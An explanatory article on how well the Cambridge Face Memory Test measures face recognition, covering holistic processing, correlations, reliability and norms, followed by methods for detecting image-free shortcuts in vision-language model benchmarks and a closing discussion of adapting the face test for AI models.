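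The researchers measured her holistic processing with the *composite effect*. They joined the top half of one person's face to the bottom half of another's. When the halves line up, most people see what looks like a new person and identify the top half more slowly or less accurately. This interference largely disappears when the halves are misaligned. The difference shows how strongly someone combines the parts of a face, even when told to ignore one of them.

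S.P. had a composite effect of normal size in three experiments with different faces. In two of them she also saw the faces upside down, and the effect disappeared, as it does for most people. This rules out trouble keeping her attention on one half of the face as the explanation for the effect. The tasks' reliability ranged from 0.49 to 0.75, so no single result would have been convincing, but three consistent results are fairly strong evidence.

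S.P. therefore seems to have severe trouble with faces despite normal holistic processing of at least one kind. It is unclear whether her inversion effect was normal, although Leong and colleagues describe it that way in their 2024 paper. She made 94 errors on the upright CFPT and 100 on the inverted version, but her upright score was already at chance, so inverting the faces could hardly make it worse. Susilo and colleagues say this result is hard to interpret.

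The composite effect and the inversion effect probably don't measure the same thing. Leong and colleagues (2026) found that CFMT scores were related to the size of people's inversion effects but not their composite effects. The scores were also related to the part-whole effect, in which people recognise a feature such as a nose better when they see it in a whole face than when they see it alone. S.P. may therefore be normal at a process that contributes little to CFMT scores but impaired at one that inversion disrupts. Or her problem may lie elsewhere, such as in processing individual features.

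Because of this uncertainty, a low CFMT score is better evidence that someone has trouble learning and recognising faces than that their holistic processing is impaired. Giving both the upright and inverted CFMT to a large group of people with prosopagnosia would help settle the question. Duchaine and Nakayama gave their eight prosopagnosic participants only the upright version. If people with prosopagnosia lack the processing that inversion disrupts, turning the faces upside down should lower their scores very little. Testing this requires upright scores far enough above chance for a drop to show.

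## Checking scores against other abilities, and setting norms

Tests with upside-down faces and prosopagnosic volunteers usually involve small groups. Researchers can also give a face test to thousands of ordinary people, along with other tests, and see which scores correlate. High correlations with other face tests are *convergent* evidence that the test measures face recognition. Low correlations with tests of other abilities are *discriminant* evidence that it does not mainly measure something else.

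*Face recognition* (Wilmer, Germine and Nakayama, 2014) describes two cases in which researchers knew that a face test correlated weakly with tests of other abilities, but had not compared it with another face test, and drew the wrong conclusion. A social intelligence test from the 1920s included a section in which people learned the names of 12 faces. Its average correlation with the other sections was only 0.22, and critics took such low correlations as a sign that the test was invalid. The 1997 edition of the Wechsler Memory Scale, a widely used set of memory tests, added a face section, but the next edition dropped it after similar complaints. Wilmer and colleagues think both sections measured a separate ability that nobody went on to study. This is possible, but a test on which everyone guessed would also correlate with nothing. Comparing each section with another face test would have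 helped to show which explanation was right.

### What CFMT scores go with

Researchers have both kinds of evidence for the CFMT. Most of these figures come from the pooled results that Wilmer and colleagues report, and many of those results are from volunteers tested online.

| Compared with the CFMT | People | Correlation | Shared variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Face Perception Test | 124 | 0.60 | 36% |
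| Famous faces | 1,219 | 0.52 | 27% |
| People's rating of how well they recognise celebrities | 190 | 0.37 | 14% |
| Memory for abstract art | 4,475 | 0.26 | 7% |
| Memory for word pairs | 3,003 | 0.17 | 3% |
| IQ (average of three studies) | not given | 0.01 | 0% |

The correlation with famous faces is the most useful of these because the two tests have little else in common. One requires people to pick out a man they first saw minutes ago, and the other to identify celebrities whose faces they learned over many years. Being good at three-option tests would not help with both. A poster in the Cognitive Neuroscience Society's *Schedule of Events* (2025) reports almost the same correlation, 0.55, in each of two further samples.

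The correlation with the perception test is less consistent. The same poster reports correlations of 0.56 and 0.55, but Murray and Bate found only 0.15 to 0.17 between the perception test and the three CFMT sections. Their 49 participants had all volunteered because they had trouble with faces, which may explain the difference. If some people volunteer because they see faces poorly and others because they forget them, the two abilities will be less correlated in that group than in the general population.

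Estimates of the correlation with intelligence also vary. *Face recognition* gives an average of 0.01 after a correction for the narrow range of IQs in the studies, while *Use-inspired basic research on individual differences in face identification* says IQ explains 3 or 4 per cent of the variation in face identification, which implies a correlation of up to 0.2. By either estimate, general intelligence explains very little of the variation in scores. The tests' simple instructions and single key presses probably help keep the correlation low, since a test that required more reasoning would favour people who reason well.

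The pattern also seems to hold among people who are poor at recognising faces. In *Capturing specific abilities as a window into human individuality*, Wilmer, Germine and colleagues (2013) analysed face, art and word-pair scores from 1,471 people tested online, and found that face memory was distinct from the other two abilities across the whole range of ability.

### How an unreliable test hides a correlation

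A low correlation is good discriminant evidence only if the comparison test is reliable. Luck in either test weakens the correlation between them, roughly as follows:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test A × reliability of test B)

Dennett, McKone and colleagues (2011), in *The Cambridge Car Memory Test*, give an example of how bad this can get. An earlier study had compared memory for faces with memory for individual Labradors, and the Labrador test turned out to have a reliability of only 0.31. Suppose that the two abilities really correlate at 0.60 and that the face test has a reliability of 0.90. The researcher would then expect to observe

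0.60 × √(0.90 × 0.31) ≈ 0.32.

The abilities to remember dogs and to remember faces would share 36 per cent of their variance, but the scores would share only 10 per cent. Even if the two abilities were the same, the scores would correlate at only 0.53.

The same formula, turned round, corrects a correlation that researchers have already observed. The abstract art test has a reliability of 0.79, and Dennett and colleagues cite a reliability of 0.90 for the CFMT, so the corrected correlation is

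0.26 / √(0.90 × 0.79) ≈ 0.31.

The correction raises the shared variance from 7 per cent to about 10 per cent, so unreliability is not the main reason the art correlation is low. But the art test is not an ideal comparison either, because paintings are flat and the test's format differs from the CFMT's.

Dennett and colleagues' car test avoids both problems, because it shows solid objects and has the same format as the CFMT. Its reliability was 0.84 among 153 young adults. Among the 142 who also took the CFMT, scores on the two tests had only a modest correlation. Men did much better than women on the car test, whereas the sexes score about equally on the CFMT. If both tests mainly measured a general memory for pictures, a large sex difference on one should have appeared on the other.

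However, the car test is itself confounded by knowledge of cars. People who knew more about real makes and models scored higher, perhaps because they could remember a target as "like an Audi, but with rounder headlights". This knowledge doesn't help with faces, so it lowers the correlation between the two tests. The formula can't correct for this, because knowledge of cars is stable and makes the car test look more reliable.

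### A general ability to recognise objects

Isabel Gauthier, Jennifer Richler and their colleagues test people with several categories of object and look at what the scores have in common, so that they don't rely on any one category. They call this common factor *o*, a general ability to tell apart similar things of the same kind. *Domain-general object recognition predicts human ability to tell real from AI-generated faces* (Chow, McGugin and Gauthier, 2025) describes a study by Richler and colleagues in which *o* accounted for 89 per cent of the variance across perception and memory tasks with several kinds of invented object. Chow and colleagues think face recognition is a narrower ability within *o*. If so, part of what face tests have in common is general skill with objects.

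A small calculation shows why using several categories matters. Suppose that four object tests each correlate at 0.30 with a face test and at 0.30 with one another. Their combined score would correlate with the face test at

(4 × 0.30) / √(4 + 12 × 0.30) ≈ 0.44.

Any single test would share 9 per cent of its variance with the face test, but the tests combined would share 19 per cent. The low correlations with the art and car tests could therefore understate how much general object recognition contributes to the CFMT.

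The two sides disagree less than they seem to, mainly over how much of a face score comes from *o*. When Wilmer and colleagues call face recognition a specific ability, they mean that it has little to do with general intelligence, and they explicitly distinguish this from whether the brain handles faces separately. Chow and colleagues accept that some abilities apply only to faces. There is strong evidence that the CFMT measures more than object recognition, but it doesn't rule out some contribution from object recognition, and the students who scored 42 with upside-down faces suggest that it contributes something.

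Twin studies favour a largely separate ability. Wilmer, Germine and colleagues (2010), in *Human face recognition ability is specific and highly heritable*, found that CFMT scores correlated at 0.70 between identical twins and 0.29 between fraternal twins. Yovel, Wilmer and Duchaine (2014), in *What can individual differences reveal about face processing?*, give the sample sizes as 164 and 125 pairs. Identical twins share all their genes and fraternal twins about half, so doubling the gap gives a rough estimate of how much of the variation is genetic:

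2 × (0.70 − 0.29) = 0.82.

This estimate of genetic influence is too high, because under the simple model behind the formula, the share of variation due to genes cannexceed the identical twins' correlation of 0.70. The excess may come from sampling error or from genes that act in combination. Still, the results suggest that genes explain much of the variation in scores.

A test's genetic overlap with other abilities is better evidence of what it measures than heritability alone, since a test that mostly measured eyesight could also produce heritable scores. Medical Xpress (2015) reports that a twin study by Shakeshaft and Plomin found face recognition to be genetically independent of both general cognitive ability and object recognition. This is hard to explain if the CFMT mainly measures a general skill with objects, though the study's object score may have had the same weakness as any measure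 based on one category.

In their own experiment, Chow and colleagues showed 250 people pairs of faces, one real and one generated by an AI model, and asked which was real. Measures of *o* predicted success better than measures of face recognition did. A test designer therefore cannot assume that a task requires face recognition just because all its pictures are of faces.

### Do the scores reflect everyday recognition?

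Megreya and Burton's claim that "unfamiliar faces are not faces" raises a bigger problem, because people mostly need to recognise faces they already know. According to Tree and colleagues, in three experiments behind this claim, scores at matching upright unfamiliar faces correlated at 0.73 to 0.82 with scores at matching upside-down ones. In another, scores with upright unfamiliar faces correlated at 0.01 with accuracy at recognising upright familiar faces, but at 0.61 when the familiar faces were upside down.

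Tree and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in existing data from 133 unimpaired people who had matched faces by identity or emotion. The tasks presented the faces together, one after another, or as a set to sort. Upright and inverted scores correlated highly within every task. When the researchers looked for groups of related scores, the scores grouped by task rather than by whether the faces were upright. They take this as further evidence that such tests are a poor guide to everyday face recognition.

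A high correlation between upright and inverted scores doesn't show that people process upright and inverted faces in the same way. If inversion lowered everyone's score by exactly 20 points, the two sets of scores would correlate perfectly, even though inversion had disrupted something important. But the correlation would still be a problem for the tests, which are meant to explain why some people score higher than others. If everyone loses the same amount, whatever inversion disrupts doesn't explain those differences.

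The criticism is much stronger for matching tests than for the CFMT. Yovel and colleagues point out that scores with famous and unfamiliar faces correlate when both tests involve memory, and that most people with prosopagnosia are impaired at recognizing both. In the 2025 poster, famous-face scores correlated at 0.55 with the CFMT but only about 0.35 with the Cambridge Face Perception Test, which also suggests that memory makes a difference.

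A correlation of 0.55 still leaves 70 per cent of the variance in famous-face scores unexplained. Some of that is due to luck, and some to how much television people watch or how well they remember names. Murray and Bate reduced these last two effects by showing participants the name of each celebrity they had missed and excluding celebrities they did not know. The CFMT also correlates at 0.37 with people's ratings of themselves on a single question about celebrities. That is high for a self-report, since the average across 169 studies of other kinds of memory was 0.15. So the CFMT appears to be a useful measure of everyday recognition, but not accurate enough to predict how well a particular person copes at work or at a party.

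### Whose scores to compare with

A clinician can't interpret a score of 42 well without knowing what similar people without prosopagnosia would get. The usual cutoff is based on the scores of Duchaine and Nakayama's 50 students, so people without prosopagnosia can fail if they belong to a group that finds the test harder for other reasons. For example, if scores are normally distributed and unimpaired people in some group average five points less than the students, with the same spread, over 9 per cent of them would score 42 or below, compared with under 3 per cent of the students.

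The ethnicity of the faces can put people at this kind of disadvantage, because they tend to recognise faces from their own ethnic group better. Even smaller differences in appearance can matter. Dennett and colleagues cite an experiment in which memory for Turkish and German faces depended on whether the participants were Turkish or German. Someone who grew up in Beijing could do badly on the CFMT's white American faces but have no trouble recognising people at home. Norms from other people who grew up there would correct the cutoff, but a test with Chinese faces is better because it also removes the extra difficulty.

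Age seems to matter less, at least up to middle age. Murray and Bate used the student norms to judge participants whose average age was about 50. They defend this by citing a larger and more varied sample with a mean score of 58.2 and a standard deviation of 8.3, which gives almost the same cutoff. For a patient of 80, a clinician should look for norms from people of that age. If the older people in a norm sample are mostly white and the younger ones are more mixed, a test that uses white faces will understate how much scores decline with age.

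Because men score much higher than women on the car test, Murray and Bate used separate cutoffs, counting 36 or below as impaired for women and 40 or below for men. Dennett and colleagues mention two earlier studies that used pictures of cars to test men with prosopagnosia and compared their scores with those of a mixed group of men and women. That comparison would make a man's memory for objects look better than it is, and so make his problem look more specific to faces.

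Clinicians also have to be careful when one score falls just below a cutoff and another just above. In Murray and Bate's study, one man scored 42 on the CFMT, which counts as impaired, and 41 on the car test, which does not. Those scores don't show that he had trouble only with faces. Of the 23 people who failed the face test and passed the car test, only nine had a reliably larger gap than usual between the two scores.

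*Tests of Unfamiliar Facial Identity Memory*, a page from Duchaine's laboratory, lists several other versions of the CFMT and the researchers who made them.

| Version | Main change | Made by |
|---|---|---|
| Australian | Different male faces | Elinor McKone's laboratory |
| Chinese | Chinese faces | Jia Liu's laboratory |
| Long form | 30 extra items, to identify exceptionally good recognisers | Richard Russell |
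| Female long form | Women's faces, with 102 items or 72 | Myles Arrington and Suzy Scherf |
| CFMT-2 and CFMT-3 | Computer-generated faces | Caitlyn Carey and Laura Germine |

Each version of the test, including the children's version that Dalrymple and colleagues used, needs its own norms. For example, a score of 43 counts as impaired on the Australian version but not on the original. Murray and Bate say that many researchers are reluctant to use computer-generated faces for diagnosis, because people do not seem to process them the same way as real ones.

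### Taking the test twice

Murray and Bate were the first to measure how consistent CFMT scores are when the same people retake the test. The correlation between first and second scores was 0.68 for their 70 participants, just below the 0.70 that researchers often treat as the minimum.

The effect on diagnosis was large. On the first attempt, 37 people scored 42 or less, and 17 of those passed on the second. Two others passed the first time and failed the second, one of them falling from 50 to 31. (The paper's discussion gives 17 as the number who still failed, but its detailed results show that 17 is the number who went on to pass.)

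Practice explains part of this, since the average score rose by almost five points. However, the ten people who first took the test in the laboratory and later passed improved by 13.4 points on average. Some of them had probably been unlucky or tired the first time. A group chosen for low scores includes people who did worse than usual, so its average tends to rise on a second attempt even without practice.

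The size of the practice effect did not detectably depend on the time between attempts, although the laboratory group waited more than three and a half years on average and the online group less than five months. People who struggle with faces are unlikely to have remembered six strangers for years. They may instead have learned how to approach the test, as Murray and Bate suggest when discussing the Australian version. Of the 25 people who failed the CFMT at first and also took that version, 12 passed it. Nearly the same proportion passed the original test the second time, which suggests that seeing the same faces again was not the main reason for the improvement.

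### The margin of error around one score

The *standard error of measurement* expresses this uncertainty in points. It estimates how much a person's scores would vary around their own average if they could take the test many times without learning from it:

standard error = standard deviation × √(1 − reliability)

The students' standard deviation was 7.9, and Dennett and colleagues cite a study by Bowles and colleagues that put the CFMT's reliability at 0.88. This gives

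7.9 × √(1 − 0.88) ≈ 2.7 points.

About 95 per cent of a person's scores fall within two standard errors of their average, so someone who scores 45 could have a true average anywhere from about 40 to 50, a range that includes the cutoff of 42. Someone whose true average was 45 would score 42 or less about 18 per cent of the time.

That reliability is calculated from how well the items agree within one session, so it leaves out anything that affects the whole session, such as a bad night's sleep. Murray and Bate's results include such effects. The change from first to second attempt had a standard deviation of 8.06 points, and if both attempts contributed equally to that variation, the error in each was 8.06/√2 ≈ 5.7 points.

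| Basis of the estimate | Standard error | Averages compatible with a score of 45 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among items, highest published value (0.90) | 2.5 | 40 to 50 |
| Agreement among items, lowest published value (0.83) | 3.3 | 39 to 51 |
| Change between two attempts | 5.7 | 34 to 56 |

The widest range is probably somewhat too wide, because some people benefit more from practice than others. But even the narrowest range includes both passing and failing scores, so a single result near the cutoff is not enough to diagnose or rule out prosopagnosia.

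The usual safeguard is to require poor scores on two of three tests: the CFMT, the Cambridge Face Perception Test and a test of famous faces. Murray and Bate object that the tests measure different abilities. Someone who sees faces normally and recognises celebrities but cannot learn new faces would fail only the CFMT, and so would not get a diagnosis, however severe the problem.

They recommend giving a second test of memory for unfamiliar faces, preferably on another day. In their sample, scores on the original and Australian versions correlated at 0.58. By a standard formula, the average of the two would have a reliability of (2 × 0.58)/(1 + 0.58) ≈ 0.73, better than either alone but still not high. Leaving out the noise sections would save time and change few diagnoses. On the first 48 items of the original test, a cutoff of 33 identified 36 of the 37 people who had failed the full version,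 along with three who had passed it.

A person who scores 45 but has struggled with faces all her life should take another version of the test before anyone tells her that nothing is wrong, and someone who scores 40 but has never noticed a problem should do the same before getting a diagnosis.

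## Removing the image from AI vision tests

A vision-language model is an AI model that takes images and text and answers in text. Developers usually use a benchmark, a fixed set of questions about pictures or videos, to measure how well it handles images. A model can often answer correctly without the image, much as many people passed the Warrington test with the faces covered. To check for this, a tester sends the model each question and its answer options without the image and counts how many it still gets right.

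### The blind baseline and the gap

The vision-blind gap estimates how much the image adds to the score. It is the score with the image minus the *blind baseline*, the score without it. These numbers mean little unless the tester also works out the score expected from guessing.

In *Mirage* (2026), Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues tested three models on MMMU-Pro, a set of 1,730 academic questions. Each question has four options, so guessing would score about 25 per cent. The percentages below for tests without images come from their counts of correct answers.

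| Model | Sighted | Blind | Gap | Blind score above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0 | 44.6 | 36.4 | 19.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 76.0 | 47.9 | 28.1 | 22.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0 | 49.6 | 18.4 | 24.6 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest score of any model with the images and the highest without them. It scored 43 points above chance with the images, and it could get 24.6 of those points, or 57 per cent, without them. For Gemini 3 Pro the share is 35 per cent. Gemini 3 Pro scored 13 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro with the images, but the images added about twice as many points to its score.

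Asadi and colleagues divide a model's score without the images by its score with them. Across four models and six benchmarks, they found that models kept 70 to 80 per cent of their accuracy on average when the images were removed. This ratio exaggerates the problem because it counts lucky guesses as answers found through shortcuts. A model that scores 80 per cent on a yes/no test with the images, and guesses at random without them, keeps 62.5 per cent of its accuracy without using any shortcut. One of the six benchmarks consists entirely of yes/no questions.

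The chance score can also be higher than one divided by the number of options. In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) examined VSI-Bench, which has 5,130 questions about objects and distances in videos of rooms. The right answer to over half of its counting questions is "2", so a model that always answers "2" gets most of them right without a video. A tester should therefore compare a blind score with the best score a model could get by giving the same answer every time. Reading the blind answers also helps, since a long run of identical ones is easy to spot.

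### What models can answer without looking

Brown and colleagues found that GPT-4o, a model from 2024, could answer 52.3 per cent of the multiple-choice questions in MMMU, the predecessor of MMMU-Pro, without the images. Newer models can also answer many benchmark questions from the text alone. In *MMGist* (June 2026), Yuan, Ruan and colleagues gave five newer but fairly small models, including GPT-5 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, only the text of 18 benchmarks and sampled eight answers to every question. The average score was 51.2 per cent on MMMU and 66.7 per cent on AI2D, a benchmark of questions about diagrams.

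Models can answer video benchmark questions without the video about as often as they can answer image benchmark questions without the image. In *Watch Before You Answer* (April 2026), Zhang, Hwang and colleagues withheld the videos of three widely used benchmarks from seven models and concluded that text alone is enough to answer 40 to 60 per cent of the questions. That estimate includes lucky guesses, which the last column of the table removes using the same correction applied earlier to the CFMT.

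| Benchmark | Guessing | GPT-4o, blind | Gemini 3.1 Pro, blind | Gemini 3.1 Pro, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoMME | 25.0 | 47.0 | 58.2 | 44 |
| VideoMMMU | 9.8 | 38.6 | 61.1 | 57 |
| MMVU | 19.8 | 46.6 | 63.4 | 54 |

People can also easily answer some of these questions without the image. One asks where someone is pouring cooking oil, and the options are the sink, the floor, the counter and the wok. Another asks what supports a person climbing down a cliff, and anyone who knows about climbing will say a rope. In other cases, the wording of the question points to the answer, or a guess based on a typical scene, such as a cat grooming itself, happens to match the image.

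VideoMME tried to screen out questions that a leading model of the time could answer without the video. MMMU-Pro did the same for images, using text-only models, yet newer models answer almost half of its questions correctly without the images. Such screening goes out of date as models learn more about the world, so testers need to measure how each new model scores without the images or video.

Even a very strong model can get a low blind score. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) contains 522 questions about what a picture or video implies, such as whether a car would fit between two parked ones. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 53.6 per cent right with the images and videos and 6.6 per cent without them, while people got 93.1 per cent. The model answered only four questions correctly on all three blind attempts. Models have to write their own answers, so they can't eliminate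 implausible options, and most of the correct blind answers were to questions with only two possible answers.

Guo and colleagues ran the blind control on the best model they tested, which is the right choice if a tester can afford to run it on only one. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) reports that six open models lost 34 to 61 points without the image, but the budget did not cover blind runs of the proprietary models. The questions may be sound, but a model with more knowledge could still answer some of them without the image.

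### Covering only part of the picture

Removing the whole image is a cruder control than covering the faces, because it detects cues in the text but not in the rest of the picture.

Lan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing without Looking*, show how much a blind baseline can miss. They used POPE, a benchmark that asks whether a particular object is in a photograph. Seven open models scored close to chance without an image, so POPE looks sound by that measure. But when the researchers blacked out only the object in photographs that contained it, Qwen3-VL-32B still answered "yes" to 90 per cent of the questions, down from 96 per cent with the original photographs.

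The black patch followed the object's outline, so its shape may have revealed what the object was. Blacking out a rectangle around the object removed that clue, but five of the seven models still answered "yes" more than half the time. When the researchers replaced the object with an unrelated one, six models answered "yes" to between 27 and 63 per cent of the questions. The models were probably relying on the rest of the scene, since a baseball field makes a baseball glove likely whether or not one is visible. A general tendency to answer "yes" is a less likely explanation, because the models had little preference for either answer when there was no image.

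### Taking away the question

Testers can also keep the image and remove the question. Kołos, Statkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Jako Tako or Fluent?*, ran both controls on PoVisLE, their benchmark of Polish language and culture. These are the multiple-choice results for three models:

| Model | Everything shown | No question | No image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B (thinking mode) | 65.9 | 56.0 | 29.1 |
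| GPT-5.4 | 62.5 | 47.7 | 24.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 61.3 | 53.0 | 4.4 |

The models did nearly as well without the question, probably because only one of the options fitted the picture. If a photograph shows a stork and the options are four kinds of bird, a model can choose the right one without reading the question. It still has to recognise the stork, so this is a bigger problem for a test of Polish, where the model may not have needed to understand the Polish question, than for a test of vision. Whether it matters more to remove the image or the question depends on the ability being tested.

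The blind scores in the last column are harder to interpret. Kołos and colleagues count an answer as correct only if the model picks it in every rotation of the options, and they give the chance level as 0.38 per cent. That is roughly right for a model that guesses afresh each time, since with four options it would have to be lucky four times in a row:

(1/4)⁴ ≈ 0.4 per cent.

But a model that, for some arbitrary reason, picks the same answer however the options are rotated will be right about a quarter of the time. GPT-5.4's 24 per cent is therefore weak evidence of a leak, even though it is about 60 times the stated chance level.

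A third version removes both the image and the question and leaves only the answer options. Kołos and colleagues cite work by Balepur and colleagues showing that language models can do surprisingly well on text benchmarks when they see only the options. If a model did well on this version, it would mean that the options give the answer away, for example because the right one is worded more carefully than the others.

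Kołos and colleagues used these controls to repair questions while building the benchmark. When models did well with only the image and the options, the team made the wrong options more plausible, added more options or asked for a written answer. They rewrote or dropped questions that models could answer without the image.

### Training on the test set

An ordinary blind baseline measures what a model can already answer without the image, but not what it could learn to answer from regularities in the questions. This matters because developers often train models on data produced in the same way as the test. In an extreme example, Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on the questions and answers of a chest X-ray benchmark, without any X-rays. On new questions from the same benchmark, it beat every leading vision-language model they compared it with, and radiologists by more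 than ten percentage points on average.

In November 2025, Brown and colleagues proposed that designers look for such regularities before they release a benchmark. They call this "training on the test set", and it works as follows:

1. Remove the images and keep the text of the questions, the options and the right answers.
2. Divide the questions at random into five parts.
3. Train a text-only model on four parts, then have it answer the fifth. Repeat until each part has had its turn as the fifth.
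4. Give each question a bias score. For multiple choice, this is the probability that the model assigned to the right option. For a numerical answer, it is a measure of how close the model came.
5. Rewrite or remove the questions with the highest scores, then start again, because removing some questions changes how predictable the others are.

The model never trains on a question before answering it, so it can't succeed by memorising that question's answer. Training can only help through patterns the question shares with the rest of the test. The gain from training is the difference between the model's score and its score before any training. Brown and colleagues did this with the model Qwen2-7B and calculated the gains from unrounded scores.

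| Benchmark | Blind score before training | Blind score after training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | 17.9 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | 13.1 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | 5.4 |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | 4.1 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

The method can find problems that a blind baseline misses. Before training, the model scored 25.5 per cent on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions and 24.2 per cent on MMStar, both close to chance, so the two tests looked equally sound. After training, its score rose by 13.6 points on the VSI-Bench questions but only 5.4 on MMStar.

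Many of the patterns a model can learn from VSI-Bench are very simple. Dishwashers in the benchmark average 90 centimetres along their longest side, with a standard deviation of 3, so a model that has learned the average doesn't need the video to estimate a dishwasher's size. Learning the average helps much less for ceiling lights, whose mean is 72 centimetres with a standard deviation of 56.

Brown and colleagues then revised VSI-Bench. They wrote rules by hand for each type of question, based on how predictable the answers were, and removed 2,768 questions, or 54 per cent. To see whether this helped, they used LLaVA-Video-7B, a small open model they had trained on 10,000 questions generated from the same templates. On the original benchmark, that training had raised the model's score by 20.4 points with the videos and 18.8 points without them, so very little of the improvement depended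 on the videos.

On the revised set, the trained model's blind score fell from 44.7 to 32.0 and its sighted score from 57.1 to 48.7, so the gap widened from 12.4 to 16.7 points. Removing the same number of questions at random left the gap at 12.4, so the improvement came from which questions were removed. An automatic version of the procedure widened the gap less, to between 14.1 and 14.7 points. Of seven models tested, only the two with the highest original blind scores changed much, which makes sense if the others had not learned the patterns.

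The method did not help with MMMU. When Brown and colleagues removed the 100 multiple-choice questions on which training had raised the blind model's score the most, another model's gap rose from 6.7 to 7.5 points. In 1,000 random removals of the same size, the gap ranged from 4.6 to 8.8 points.

### Patterns in the test and knowledge of the world

The result for MMMU is what one would expect if models use knowledge they already have to answer its questions without the image. GPT-4o could answer half of them, but Qwen2-7B gained nothing from training on the rest of the test. The test contained few patterns to learn, so this kind of pruning had little to remove.

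The designer can break up learnable patterns in the test itself. Adding rooms with one chair or five makes "2" a worse guess for the number of chairs, and choosing objects that vary in size makes the average size a worse guess. But rebalancing the test doesn't remove a model's knowledge of how tall refrigerators usually are. The designer has to ask questions that general knowledge can't answer, such as which of two particular refrigerators is taller, or find pictures in which the usual answer is wrong.

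New photographs don't prevent a model from guessing an answer from the question alone. Almost 30 per cent of the images in PoVisLE come from the annotators' private collections, so models are unlikely to have seen them in training. But if the question is what a climber is holding on to, a model can answer "a rope" without the image.

An older benchmark, VQA v2, counters both patterns and knowledge by pairing each question with two similar images that have different answers. A model that sees only the text can't tell the two versions apart, so if it gives the same answer to both, it gets at most one right, however much it knows. The drawback is the work of finding a suitable second image for every question.

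### Refusals and the wording of the prompt

A model can score low without the image because it declined to answer. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-5.5 returned nothing for 78.9 per cent of the questions when the image was missing and 38.4 per cent when it was present, so refusal may not be the only reason for the missing answers. Either way, the answers it did give without the image are too few and too unrepresentative to show how much the questions give away.

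Claude Sonnet 5's 4.4 per cent on PoVisLE probably has a similar explanation, since always choosing the same arbitrary option would have scored far higher. When the image is present, there is no reason for a refusal, and Claude can use any clue in the text that it left unused before, so the low score doesn't show that the questions are safer with Claude than with Qwen.

The wording of the prompt also affects the score. Many testers tell the model that the image is missing and ask for its best guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this with sending GPT-5.1 the ordinary question without mentioning the missing image. The model scored lower on all three benchmarks when told to guess, so a tester who only asks for guesses is likely to underestimate how much of a test can be answered without the image. They suggest that a model that isn't told behaves as though it had an image and draws on subtler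 patterns in the test, which is plausible but untested.

Models also reject unanswerable questions far more often when asked whether the question can be answered. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (He and Chen, 2026) used photographs that lacked the information needed for the question. Three proprietary models declined to answer only 16.3 per cent of the time on average when asked the question directly, but correctly said it couldn't be answered 94.9 per cent of the time when asked whether it could. Testers also can't rely on adding an "unknown" option, because six of seven models in the study by Lan and colleagues never chose it when the image was missing.

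The safest approach is to use the ordinary prompt, count refusals separately from wrong answers, and repeat the test with an instruction to choose an option. If a model still refuses, a text-only model trained on the questions avoids the problem, because it has learned to answer every time.

### What happens when leaky questions are removed

A model that can answer a question without the image may still use the image when it has one. For example, it may know that climbers use ropes and also detect the rope in the picture. *Mirage Probes* (2026) points out that researchers can't tell whether a model used the image from that answer alone, and have to infer it by comparing the answers given with and without the image. Even identical answers don't show whether the model used the image, because it can reach the same answer either way. The experiments with covered faces had the same limitation.

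Removing every question that a model can answer without the image therefore discards some valid ones. Yuan and colleagues removed a question if their five models' average blind accuracy was above 50 per cent, or above 80 per cent for yes/no questions. This cut 40.7 per cent of the original 23,250 questions. After they also removed questions that were too easy or faulty, 15.7 per cent of MMMU remained. The ranking of 27 models hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.98 between the full and reduced sets, so the leaks had mainly inflated scores.

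Asadi and colleagues used a stricter filter, which removed a question if any one of three models got it right blind. About three quarters of the questions in each of three benchmarks went, and the ranking of the models changed on two of them. However, three models guessing at random among four options would get at least one right answer on

1 − (3/4)³ ≈ 58 per cent

of the questions. Many of the removed questions may have had nothing wrong with them. Sampling several answers from each model, as Yuan and colleagues did, makes it much less likely that luck will condemn a question.

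The strict filter also distorts the scores on the questions that remain. On MicroVQA, a benchmark of microscope images with five options per question, filtering lowered GPT-5.1's score with images from 61.5 to 15.4 per cent, below the 20 per cent expected from guessing. The filter keeps only questions that GPT-5.1 got wrong without the image, so it is wrong again whenever seeing the image doesn't change its answer. A model that ignored the images and repeated its earlier answers would score zero. Asadi and colleagues rightly advise against treating these scores as absolute measures or comparing them with those of models that were not part of the filtering.

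Removing questions can also change what a test measures. The revision of VSI-Bench removed 86 per cent of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2 per cent of the easy ones. Easy questions rose from 22 to 55 per cent of that category, so its average score now covers a different mix of tasks. Brown and colleagues present the revised set as a separate benchmark for this reason. Where practical, rewriting a leaky question or pairing it with a second image is better than deleting it, because the benchmark then still tests the intended skill.

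## Adapting the face memory test for an AI model

No published study seems to have given the CFMT to a vision-language model. In *Visual Language Models show widespread visual deficits on neuropsychological tests*, Tangtartharakul and Storrs (2025) gave three commercial models 51 vision tests, many of them clinical tests for people. They left out the CFMT because they thought its time limits and memory component were unsuitable for such models, and instead used the Dartmouth Face Perception Test, a 40-item children's test that shows the target face and the options together.

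The Cambridge Face Memory Test (CFMT) would need changes to work on an AI model, but most of its controls either carry over or have a reasonable substitute.

| Control in the CFMT | What it does for people | What happens with a model |
|---|---|---|
| Hair cropped, blemishes removed | Stops people using a haircut or a mole | Carries over |
| Same pose and lighting for all three options | Stops people picking the odd one out | Carries over, but image size and file format must match too |
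| New photographs at test | Stops people recognising the picture | Carries over |
| Unfamiliar men | Gives everyone the same starting point | Works only if the photographs have never been online |
| Three seconds per study picture | Limits study | No direct equivalent |
| Study pictures removed before the choice | Makes people rely on memory | Fails if the pictures stay in the model's input |
| Gaussian noise | Prevents perfect scores | May lower scores because such pictures were rare in training |
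| One fixed order of items | Makes scores comparable | Unnecessary if each item is a separate request |
| Choice of three faces | Removes the effect of reluctance to say "yes" | Carries over, except that a model may refuse to choose |
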